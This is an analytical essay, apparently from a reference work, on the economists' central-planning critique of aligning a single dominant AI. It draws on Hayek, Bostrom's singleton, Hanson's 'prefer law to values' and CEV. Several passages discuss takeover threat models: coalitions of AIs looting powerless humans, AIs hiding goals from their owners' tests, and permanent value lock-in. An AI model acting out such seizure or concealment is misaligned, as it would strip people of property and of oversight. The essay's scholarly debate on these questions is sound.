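# The central-planning critique of aligning a single dominant AI

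## The knowledge problem and the idea of a singleton

The central-planning critique of AI alignment is an objection to one plan for making advanced AI safe. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Some people in the field expect one AI to become so powerful that no other actor can resist it, and they hope to give it good values before that happens. The critics, among them economists, libertarians and advocates of decentralized technology, think this plan repeats the mistake of the planned economy by putting one mind in charge of everyone's affairs, when no one mind can know enough to manage them. They would prefer many AI systems, controlled by many different parties and competing under shared rules.

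The critique combines two ideas. The knowledge problem came from a dispute among economists that began in 1920. The idea of a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which he imagined a state that owns all the means of production. Citizens still receive consumer goods and trade them, so these goods acquire prices. A drinker, for example, can trade his soft drinks for more beer. But nobody buys or sells coal mines or machines, because the state owns them all, so they have no prices.

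Mises uses the example of a new railway line, which would make it cheaper to move some goods but would take labour, iron, coal and machinery to build. A private builder adds up the costs in money and compares them with the savings. The planner has only a list of physical quantities in different units and no way to add them together, so he can order the line built only on the basis of vague estimates. Mises granted that the planner might know exactly which goods people most urgently need, but he would still lack a valuation of the things that go into making them. The AI version of the argument goes further by including people's values among the things a planner cannot know.

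Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered Mises in 1936. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown how to write the equilibrium of a socialist economy as a system of simultaneous equations whose solution gives the missing prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange replied that a planning board didn't need to solve them. It could start from arbitrary prices, raise the prices of goods in shortage, lower the prices of goods in surplus, and repeat until supply met demand. Lange was grateful to Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem and, as Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, proposed a statue of him for the great hall of the planning board.

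By 1967 Lange thought that computers had made even the trial and error unnecessary, because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Lange saw the market as an old, slow computer, but admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any machine and that the 1936 scheme had simply assumed that the trial and error would converge. The mood in the Soviet Union was less hopeful. In the foreword to the same edition of Mises, Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even with computers, it would take 30,000 years to draw up a complete and consistent plan for the coming year.

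Hayek argued that calculation was the smaller difficulty in central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) points out that no single mind ever has the data for a whole society. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle this week. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date. Statistics can't convey it to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

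Hayek argued that people coordinate through the price system, and his example was tin. If tin becomes scarcer, whether because a mine has closed or because someone has found a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises and people who use it start to economize. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well, so the users of those substitutes also economize. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order, even though perhaps only a handful of them know why tin became scarcer.

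Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best *scientific* knowledge, and that a single mind with all the scattered information could conceivably arrive at the same solution as the market. He disputed the assumption that any mind could come to possess all that information.

### Dispersed, tacit and undiscovered knowledge

People who invoke Hayek against an AI planner often run together three claims about knowledge, and the claims differ a good deal in strength.

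The main claim of the 1945 essay is that knowledge is *dispersed*. Dispersed knowledge can be easy to state. A warehouse manager, for example, can report surplus stock in one sentence. But a planner would need millions of such reports, which change from day to day, and nobody can say in advance which ones will matter.

*Tacit* knowledge is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. He thought the difficulty went beyond vocabulary, because we use a skill by relying on many small particulars while attending to something else, and a particular loses its meaning for us when we turn our full attention to it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from an organization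 that trains technologists in philosophy, gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She is responding to posture, rhythm of speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if asked.

The boldest claim is that some knowledge *does not exist yet*. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture, begins by remarking that it would be absurd to hold a race or an examination if we already knew who would win. Competition is worth the considerable resources it uses only where people do not know the result beforehand. On Hayek's account, economists who start from a "given" stock of scarce goods assume some of what competition has to find out, including which things are goods and how scarce they are. The Cosmos Institute's example is the Sony Walkman of 1979. Sony's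 surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita launched it anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one, partly because it now existed. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, likewise separates two services that Hayek credits to markets, using dispersed knowledge and creating new knowledge.

Hayek admitted a difficulty with this last claim. If we do not know beforehand what there is to discover, we cannot measure how much of it competition has found. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition have done better than those that do not, and Hayek thought history clearly showed that they had. He may be right, but that history compares markets with human ministries, so it is weaker evidence about a kind of planner that has never existed.

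More computing power resolves the difficulty Lange had in mind, which was solving the equations once the data are in. It helps only partly with dispersed knowledge, because the planner would still need sensors, networks and people willing to report honestly. But being dispersed does not in itself prevent knowledge from being collected. Hayek accepted this in 1968, when he said that an economy could produce more than the market does if someone could enter everybody's knowledge into a computer at one central point. He denied that anyone knew how to do it.

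Processing speed alone does not help with tacit knowledge that never arrives as data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, therefore distinguish AI's potential to turn local know-how into something a central office can store and copy from its potential to add capacity to process what is stored. Driving shows why the distinction matters. Polanyi held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Engineers have since built self-driving cars by training them on recorded driving, which shows that a skill can be copied even if nobody can put it into words. The Cosmos Institute accepts the example but replies that the bank manager is interpreting other people, which it considers a different sort of task from steering.

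Faster computation over existing records cannot produce undiscovered knowledge, because the records do not contain it. A planner would have to run its own trials or model people well enough to predict how they would react to things they have never seen. Whether AI could do that is one of the main points in dispute.

### Alignment and its target

The word "alignment" does not specify what an AI should be aligned with. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: an AI might follow someone's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can call for different actions. Suppose a traveller asks an AI to book the cheapest flight to a wedding. If it follows the instruction to the letter, it may buy a seat that lands after the ceremony. If it follows the intention, it finds a flight that arrives in time.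 An AI that served the traveller's interests might point out that the trip will put them in debt, and one that served values might bring up the emissions, though it is unclear whose values those are. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that the standard definition of alignment does not settle what values, or whose, are the proper target.

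The *alignment target* is what an AI is aligned to. It can be a list of values, one person's wishes, or a procedure for finding values. The critique applies most strongly to a target that somebody writes down once and never revises. Großmann distinguishes three obstacles to such a target. First, people disagree about what it should be. Second, even where they agree, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. Third, the target changes over time, partly because AI systems themselves change what people accept.

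The comparison with planning usually comes up with the last of these obstacles. The blog post *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025) argues that a language model aligned to the values of a few hundred years ago would seem bizarre to us, and that we have no reason to expect our own values to age better. It calls aligning AI to a fixed, unified target "an effort doomed to fail, much like central economic planning". According to the post, people in a healthy society agree on framework rules, such as property, free speech and the rule of law, that let them pursue conflicting goals.

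Hayek drew nearly the same contrast in 1968. He said that an economy in the strict sense, such as a household or a firm, is an organization in which someone uses means to serve a single ranking of ends. A market order has no ranking of its own and serves the separate purposes of everyone who takes part, even when those purposes clash. Hayek saw socialism as the wish to turn the market order into an economy with one scale of values. An AI that ran the world according to one fixed list of values would fulfill that wish completely.

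### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The term "singleton" covers much more than "an AI that rules the world". A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine if no one else could thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, provided it is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. The critics worry about one kind of singleton, a single AI system too powerful for any other actor to resist, which this report calls a *dominant AI*. The opposite of a singleton is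 a *multipolar world*, in which several AIs, or the people and organizations using them, hold power and none can overrule the rest.

A singleton also does not have to plan an economy. It could contain many kinds of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and only enforce a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micromanage, as large human bureaucracies often are. Some singletons would have these faults, but others might not. The argument against central planning in Hayek's 1945 essay therefore applies to singletons that try to direct what people do, but not to one that only keeps the peace and lets markets run.

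All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and this ability is the core of Bostrom's case for them. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. Some critics doubt this for reasons that have little to do with economics. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the political magazine Palladium, attacks the assumption that power and thought can come together in one stable, unified agency.

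### The critique in numbered premises

With these pieces in hand, the critique looks like this:

1. A good future depends on knowledge of many people's circumstances and values.
2. No single mind can obtain that knowledge.
3. A dominant AI with a fixed alignment target would act without it.
4. Nobody could then correct the error.
5. So many competing AI systems are safer than one dominant AI.

Few defenders of this argument lay it out this way. Drago and Laine (2025) come close in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they expect could make all human labour obsolete). They quote Hayek at length, apply his argument directly to a possible AI singleton, and add their own example of a superintelligent corporation that could still miss the demand for a coffee shop that you keep hearing about from your neighbours.

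Premise 1 covers "circumstances and values", but the support for each is different. Hayek's examples are nearly all about circumstances. He mentions ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", but gives no separate argument about moral knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) gives one for the smaller setting of software companies. A developer may know that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but think of this as a technical trade-off. A manager may know which users that could hurt, but have never heard of the cache, so neither sees the ethical problem. This supports the premise, but it also raises a problem for a later item in the list. Gogoll stresses that no price system gathers ethical knowledge the way prices gather information about tin. If that is right, a world of competing AIs does not gather this knowledge automatically either.

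Premise 2 means different things for different kinds of knowledge. For dispersed knowledge, it is a claim about resources and speed, which technology might overturn. It comes close to a claim about what is possible in principle when applied to knowledge that only competition creates. A critic who relies on this stronger version has to show that the good future depends on such knowledge.

Premise 3 depends mostly on the word "fixed". An AI whose target is a procedure for learning what people want would not obviously be acting without the knowledge, and an AI that only enforced framework rules would need much less of it.

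Premise 4 does not depend on Hayek's argument, and it would be a concern even if planners were usually well informed. Bostrom supports it by noting that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people can leave, foreign technology spreads into it, and reformers can point to a better example. None of these mechanisms operates in a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. This would be value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer change. He also notes that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by keeping a variety of societies within it, but this is only a partial reply because it assumes the singleton is already good.

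The conclusion, line 5, needs more support than the four lines above it provide. "Safer" is a comparison, and so far the argument has described the dangers on only one side. Someone can accept everything the argument says about fixed targets without accepting the conclusion, as Großmann more or less does. He denies that human values define a unique, static target, but argues that well-aligned individual systems can form a harmful collective through competition and feedback. On that view, having many AIs replaces one danger with another.

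### Governing badly and governing tyrannically

Critics of a dominant AI often argue both that it would govern badly because it did not know enough and that it would govern tyrannically because it, or whoever controlled it, did not care about the people under it. Premises 1 to 3 support only the first claim.

A planner can have enough knowledge and still have bad intentions. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) writes that Stalin had sufficient information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and that he used it to take as much grain from the region as possible. The famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocations, and a planner with perfect knowledge would not have prevented it. An AI could also have good intentions but too little knowledge. It might sincerely wish everyone well, yet make the world poorer and duller because it acts on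 a crude picture of what people want.

Showing that AI can gather all the scattered knowledge answers the charge of ignorance but not the charge of tyranny, and may even strengthen the latter. Drago and Laine argue that to collect what a central planner would need, a superintelligent system would require a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person and a spy in every café, and that whoever later seized the system would inherit all of this surveillance. They call this worry "Stalin risk".

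Drago and Laine add in a footnote that the knowledge problem is a reason to expect a dominant AI to run the world poorly, but no reason to expect it to fail to take over. Critics of central planning sometimes forget this, though plenty of governments keep a firm hold on territory they egregiously mismanage.

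## Robin Hanson's objection to controlling the values of future minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since at least 2009 against plans to control the values of AI. He objects more to the power a planner would need than to the limits of what a planner could know. He suggests focusing instead on whether future minds obey the law, and worrying much less about what they want.

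### Choosing a country to retire in

In October 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they wanted. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He had just attended a workshop with two dozen experts on advanced AI, who were happy to have impressive robots as long as the robots had the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

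If you had to leave your country and pick another, you would want one with people you already know and like, cheap goods, demand for your skills, and protection from theft and violence. You would not look for one whose people were dim and sickly, or choose by its answers to the World Values Survey. If you were choosing a place to retire, you would care less about demand for your skills but still want the rest.

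Hanson argues that while robots are roughly as capable as people, we should want them to be law-abiding and otherwise as capable as possible, because capable robots make better trading partners. Once they are vastly more capable, we would be like retirees. We would have little to sell, so we would mostly need them to respect our property. The universe would be so rich by then that even a modest retirement income should buy a comfortable life.

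Hanson grants that other people's values matter somewhat. You might dislike neighbours who crowd your favourite hiking trails, and welcome ones who share your taste in food because shops will then stock it. Immigrants who could outvote you might overturn the law you depend on, and very unhappy ones might revolt. But Hanson thinks peace and productivity usually matter far more than these concerns.

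Hanson made the case again in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson could find only three reasons to fear such robots, all of them also familiar reasons for fearing foreigners. The first is an instinctive fear of strangers, which he thinks explains the worry without justifying it. The second is that rich newcomers may outbid others for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, in which case he argues it is better if their values differ and they prefer mountains. The third is war and theft, which modern societies limit mainly through commitments and monitoring, and only slightly through sympathy. He advised having people and robots live among each other, so that alliances would include both, and using the same institutions to keep the peace among robots as between robots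 and people. When readers objected, he added that he was not claiming that values make no difference.

Hanson's "law" is what the previous section called framework rules, and it involves an argument about knowledge that he leaves mostly unstated. You can trade with a stranger without knowing what he wants out of life. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a related point in a response to Hanson. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best possible one according to some agreed set of values. A superhuman AI would pose the same problem. Its programmer might know which values went in, but everyone else would have to take the programmer's word for it, whereas they can check simple rules for themselves.

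Grace does not agree that trade is as good as shared values. If you and I each want pleasure for ourselves, we share a value, but that doesn't help either of us. People who hope to give AI human values mean that the AI should want *you* to have what you want. Trading with the world economy is pleasant, but it would be far better if the world economy were devoted to pleasing you. So Hanson goes too far when he concludes that we shouldn't much care what robots want. Grace still agrees with him on priorities, because she expects AI to improve in increments, with no single agent outgrowing human society for a long time. Under those conditions, law is easier to get and verify than shared values.

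### Why the strong would obey

A retiree abroad is safe because somebody stronger than the local thieves enforces the law. In 2009 Hanson said little about why robots would keep respecting the property of people who had nothing to offer and could not defend themselves. He said more in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette.

Hanson considers a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes everyone else's assets and most humans starve or die. Any coalition that briefly commands a majority of force could try this, with or without AI. Today's working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees and take their savings. Hanson doubts that kindness stops them. He writes that economists give most of the credit to legal punishment and social disapproval. Would-be robbers should also fear that a first successful grab will make a second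 one easier, with themselves as the targets, and none of these deterrents requires AIs to care about us.

Grace at first thought it unlikely that law could protect people from uncaring AI, but in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* she works out how it could and partly changes her mind. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with the victim in any smaller fight. To break it, conspirators have to win over a majority, weighted by power, at about the same time. Everyone they approach has a reason to report them, and the more people they recruit, the more likely someone is to notice. If they succeed, they end up in a smaller group whose members have just learned that robbing a minority works. A robot without sympathy could follow this reasoning as well as a person can.

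The mechanism fails if one agent is stronger than everyone else combined, because that agent is already a majority by itself. It also weakens if everyone expects the law to stop at some obvious line. If the line between humans and AIs is sharp, each AI can expect the others to join in looting humans, and can expect the looting to end there because no equally clear line divides the AIs from one another. Grace concludes that humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and that writing different laws for humans and robots would be a terrible mistake.

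Hanson's example of retirees seems less reassuring when applied to AI. Workers who might rob the old expect to grow old themselves and probably have parents, whereas no AI expects to become human. Colonial history is also a problem for his argument, because settlers who respected one another's title deeds for generations took land from people who were clearly outside their group.

In his reply to Hanson, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson's fallback argument is that AIs will think roughly as humans do because their makers will design them for roughly the kinds of jobs humans do. Carlsmith finds this argument too hasty as well, because an AI can do an office job well without caring about anything its colleagues care about.

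One later proposal is meant to give strong AIs a reason of their own to keep the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that humans and AIs under current law would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harms, as corporations can. Each side would then lose a long series of small, profitable deals if it attacked the other. Hanson had already reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it, and thinks freeing AIs would cost their owners little, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to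 near subsistence.

Even perfectly enforced property rights would not be enough for most people, because retirees need savings. Hanson divides the future world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need to run, and everyone else. The last group includes nearly everyone alive today, and they would lose most of their wealth if AI took over the economy suddenly. He suggests insurance that pays out of a global portfolio of AI-related assets if AI abruptly takes most jobs, since many people would starve without something like it.

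### "Value totalitarians"

Hanson's harshest description of the opposing plan comes from a short exchange in an academic anthology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at an AI-risk organization called the Singularity Institute, had argued that machines far more capable than people would have no reason to bargain with us. Unless somebody programmed such a machine to preserve what we value, it might destroy those things, and us, incidentally. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the same organization under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, republished Hanson's reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson argues there that the worry has little to do with machines:

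1. Human capacity has grown throughout history, and the growth has sped up in big jumps, from primates to humans to farmers to industry.
2. Values have changed as well, and they have changed faster when capacity grew faster.
3. Lifespans have not shrunk, so people now see more change within one life. They increasingly share the world with younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike.
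4. Conflict with AI would be one instance of this conflict between generations.

Hanson quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon with "descendants" in place of their references to machines, and the passage still makes sense. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon want much more certainty. They want AI with a transparent design and a clearly definable utility function (a mathematical ranking of outcomes), and they want the world to slow down until somebody knows how to build it. They are wary even of designs loosely based on the human brain, because such a mind may have no clear place to specify its goals.

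Hanson compares "value totalitarians" to political totalitarians, who control social institutions in detail to prevent political change and will give up economic growth to do it. Value totalitarians would control everything that affects values, and would give up growth in capacity until they were sure of success. Their plan needs a good deal of luck, since transparent AI must turn out to be both early and efficient. It also needs power over other people. Either every team that builds AI must agree to use the approved values, or the first team to succeed must use them and then stop everyone else.

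Hanson doubts that this is feasible, and if it were, the concentration of power would worry him. He is also uneasy about minds so committed to what they have learned that they can no longer question it. Yet he concedes that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses considered". Similarly, he wrote in the 2023 Quillette essay that a central power able to block unpopular change worldwide might be worth considering. He has been much harsher about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible.

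Of the premises in the previous section, Hanson mainly supports the fourth, that if the controllers chose the wrong values, nobody could correct the error. Very little of his objection is about knowledge. He does not say that the controllers would choose badly for lack of information, and most of his objection would still apply if they chose well.

In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson argues that it is too early to learn much about controlling future AI. He reasons that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons and organizations, and that engineers learn control best from real systems in use. This resembles Hayek's claim that some knowledge does not exist until people have tried things out. But Hanson's argument counts more against acting early than against acting centrally, because a central authority could also wait and learn. Waiting is also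 good advice only if we would survive the first mistakes.

Bensinger doubts that Muehlhauser and Salamon would accept Hanson's account of their view, and he replies on their behalf. He argues that calling something our descendant does not show that we should treat it like a child, since a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design could also be called a descendant. He also argues that a developer cannot avoid choosing an AI's values. Suppose one method of building AI produces a system friendly to humans and another produces an unfriendly one. If picking the friendly method counts as brainwashing, so does picking the unfriendly method, since either choice determines what the AI will be like. The unfriendly method is probably much easier, and a developer might choose it without considering the result, but Bensinger denies that either fact makes a moral difference.

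Carlsmith makes a similar point with a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you push the boulder towards one that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you have not brainwashed Sally. Carlsmith adds, however, that present-day AI training does not look like creating a mind from scratch, so the worry about brainwashing applies to it more strongly.

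These replies answer the charge of brainwashing well, but they do not address the charge about power. A company that gives its own AI friendly values starts ruling others only when it also prevents every other developer from building a different AI, and Hanson's rude label fits only that part of the plan.

A commenter on Bensinger's post objected to step 4, arguing that human generations disagree about which god to believe in or which enemies it is all right to kill, whereas an AI might want to convert the Earth and its occupants into computing hardware. The commenter adds that people don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors, and suspects that value totalitarianism would be a lot more popular if they did.

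Hanson thinks people who argue this way underestimate how strange human descendants will be. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he points out that human culture is very malleable, that it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace may soon increase more than fiftyfold. Our descendants would then be "unaligned" with us even if nobody built an AI.

He returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On Hanson's reading, the book argues that knowing how a mind was trained barely helps to predict what it will want once it is powerful. For example, evolution produced people who like ice cream and sucralose, which would have been very hard to predict. Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it would count equally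 against any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that past training predicts nothing, that joy is rare among possible minds, and that people can influence AI only at the start. He thinks people might instead have a long period in which to watch AI's behaviour and reward what they like.

Hanson's doubt about early influence is the more useful reply, because experience with AI systems can bear on it. His charge that the argument proves too much is weaker. Children inherit a human brain and human drives, and culture builds on these, while an AI need not share them. Hanson complains that people who expect AI values to be more alien can't explain much about why, but shared biology is at least the beginning of an explanation. One commenter on the review answered by analogy that most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, and random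 changes to a blueprint will ruin it, but it does not follow that a competent engineer can never change the design.

Carlsmith argues that if human values really will drift until our descendants seem as worthless to us as machines that make paperclips, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want *more* control, over humans as well as AIs. Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. We are, but nearly any creature would be glad of the process that gave it its values, even a creature that loves suffering. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if we could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort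 about controlling future people and thinks he is right to raise it.

Hanson has since come to see drifting values as a problem in its own right. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that capitalism will shape the cultures of AIs, since most people seem more willing to let markets run the lives of AIs than their own. He thinks competition could be strong enough to end the drift, and warns that laws tying AI to human culture would hinder this. A commenter asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation is to exclude humans entirely. Hanson has had much the same dispute with the writer Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will erode human values.

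### Whether one AI can pull far ahead

Hanson assumes a multipolar world when he argues for law. He accepts that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely than a whole world of AIs changing together to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. Grace likewise says that if the first AI is so powerful that nobody but its programmer gets a say, its values may matter most. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether one project can go from small to dominant before the others catch up. If none can, no dominant AI will arise in this way, and people who plan to align one in advance are preparing for the wrong event.

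Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement by an AI. Hanson calls such an explosion "local" when a single AI and a small team start with tiny resources and find one big innovation in software (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He expected something more like the industrial revolution, in which various people improve various technologies over decades and each advance helps with the next (summarized in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*).

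Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

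Hanson listed factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins bring in the resources for later ones. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

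In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson predicts that at some point in the next few centuries the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months or faster. But he expects each AI venture to remain a small part of that economy. Managers already take some of the value they are supposed to create for owners and customers, and competition keeps the losses tolerable. If AIs took two or four times as much, humans would still grow richer. For one venture to take over, it would have to withhold its key innovation from everyone else, excel at nearly every important task, manage enormous internal coordination problems, and act on goals that its owners' tests had failed to reveal.

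*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past growth trends can support such a forecast. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, you would work out the explosion's effects, and the history of economic growth would not help much. On this view, judging whether an AI could foom likewise requires studying how AI improves.

As of late 2026, publicly released models look more like Hanson's world than like UberTool. Several developers are near the frontier, and the best downloadable models trail by months, which suggests that information leaks about as freely as Hanson expected. Small insights have mattered too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But the key idea of the Transformer, the network design behind both models, was very simple, and much of the gain seems to have come from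 using far more computing power. Hanson's list includes differences in resources, so a developer with much more computing power than its rivals could still pull away. A leader's advantage may also be larger than it looks, because public releases don't show what a company keeps to itself.

The recursivity Yudkowsky described is growing too, because AI does a rising share of the research that produces the next AI. This favours a leader that keeps its best system private, since the system can speed up work on its successor without helping rivals. Yudkowsky has since written that AI in the 2010s scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. People still did nearly all the research then, so that decade is a poor guide to the pace of progress once AI does most of it.

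A lead of a few months matters more when capability grows faster. Suppose a leader has four rivals, each three months behind, and power grows in proportion to capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% stronger than each rival, and any two of them could restrain it. If capability doubles every three months, which is within the range Hanson forecasts for the economy, the leader is twice as strong as each rival, and it takes two of them to match it. If capability doubles every month and a half, the leader is as strong as all four together.

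## Procedures for finding values instead of fixing them

If one developer pulled far enough ahead to build a dominant AI, everybody would have a stake in what it was aligned to. The critique applies most strongly to aligning it to a fixed list of values, but the best-known proposals from people who worry about a dominant AI specify a procedure for working out what to value. They favor a procedure because, like the critics, they think people today are probably wrong about some moral questions and don't know which.

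### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this and hand him box A, you have obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

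Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by working out the volition of humanity as a whole, which he named coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Roughly, the AI would go through these steps:

1. It models people's minds, perhaps from complete readouts of their brains.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think, as with Fred and the boxes.
3. It allows for their wish to be better people. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. The AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
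4. It models how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. It looks for wishes on which the results for different people agree. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.
6. It asks whether people would want it to extrapolate their wishes in this way at all. If not, it rewrites the procedure, replaces it or shuts down.

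Such a procedure starts from today's values, but the AI acts on the values it produces. Yudkowsky argued against fixed lists for much the same reason as the critics. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI that faithfully followed ten commandments would override everything they left out. It might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He complained that people who proposed such principles never asked what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones. He also thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

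Yudkowsky wanted the AI to track how far to trust its own results. *Spread* is his word for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. All three should make the AI much more cautious about pushing people towards something than about holding them back from it. Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or switch itself off rather than guess.

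Yudkowsky also expected that CEV would choose a set of background rules small enough for people to learn, and would not run individual lives, a lot like Bostrom's unobtrusive singleton. But he left such rules out of the starting design because his guess might be wrong and rules are harder to remove than to add. While still writing the paper, he decided that even the cautious weighting of wishes might have to be removed for the same reason. CEV's limited role is therefore a prediction about what people would want, and the design does not guarantee it.

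If the extrapolation works, CEV answers premise 3 of the critique, that a dominant AI would act without knowing what people value. It is a weaker answer to premise 4, that nobody could correct a mistake. Yudkowsky writes that if people scream, the rules change, and that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But the AI makes that prediction, and if it understood people badly, it would also be bad at predicting when they will scream. Yudkowsky thinks a politician should never claim to be following Fred's volition when Fred protests. He holds an AI to a different standard because he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it.

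### The long reflection

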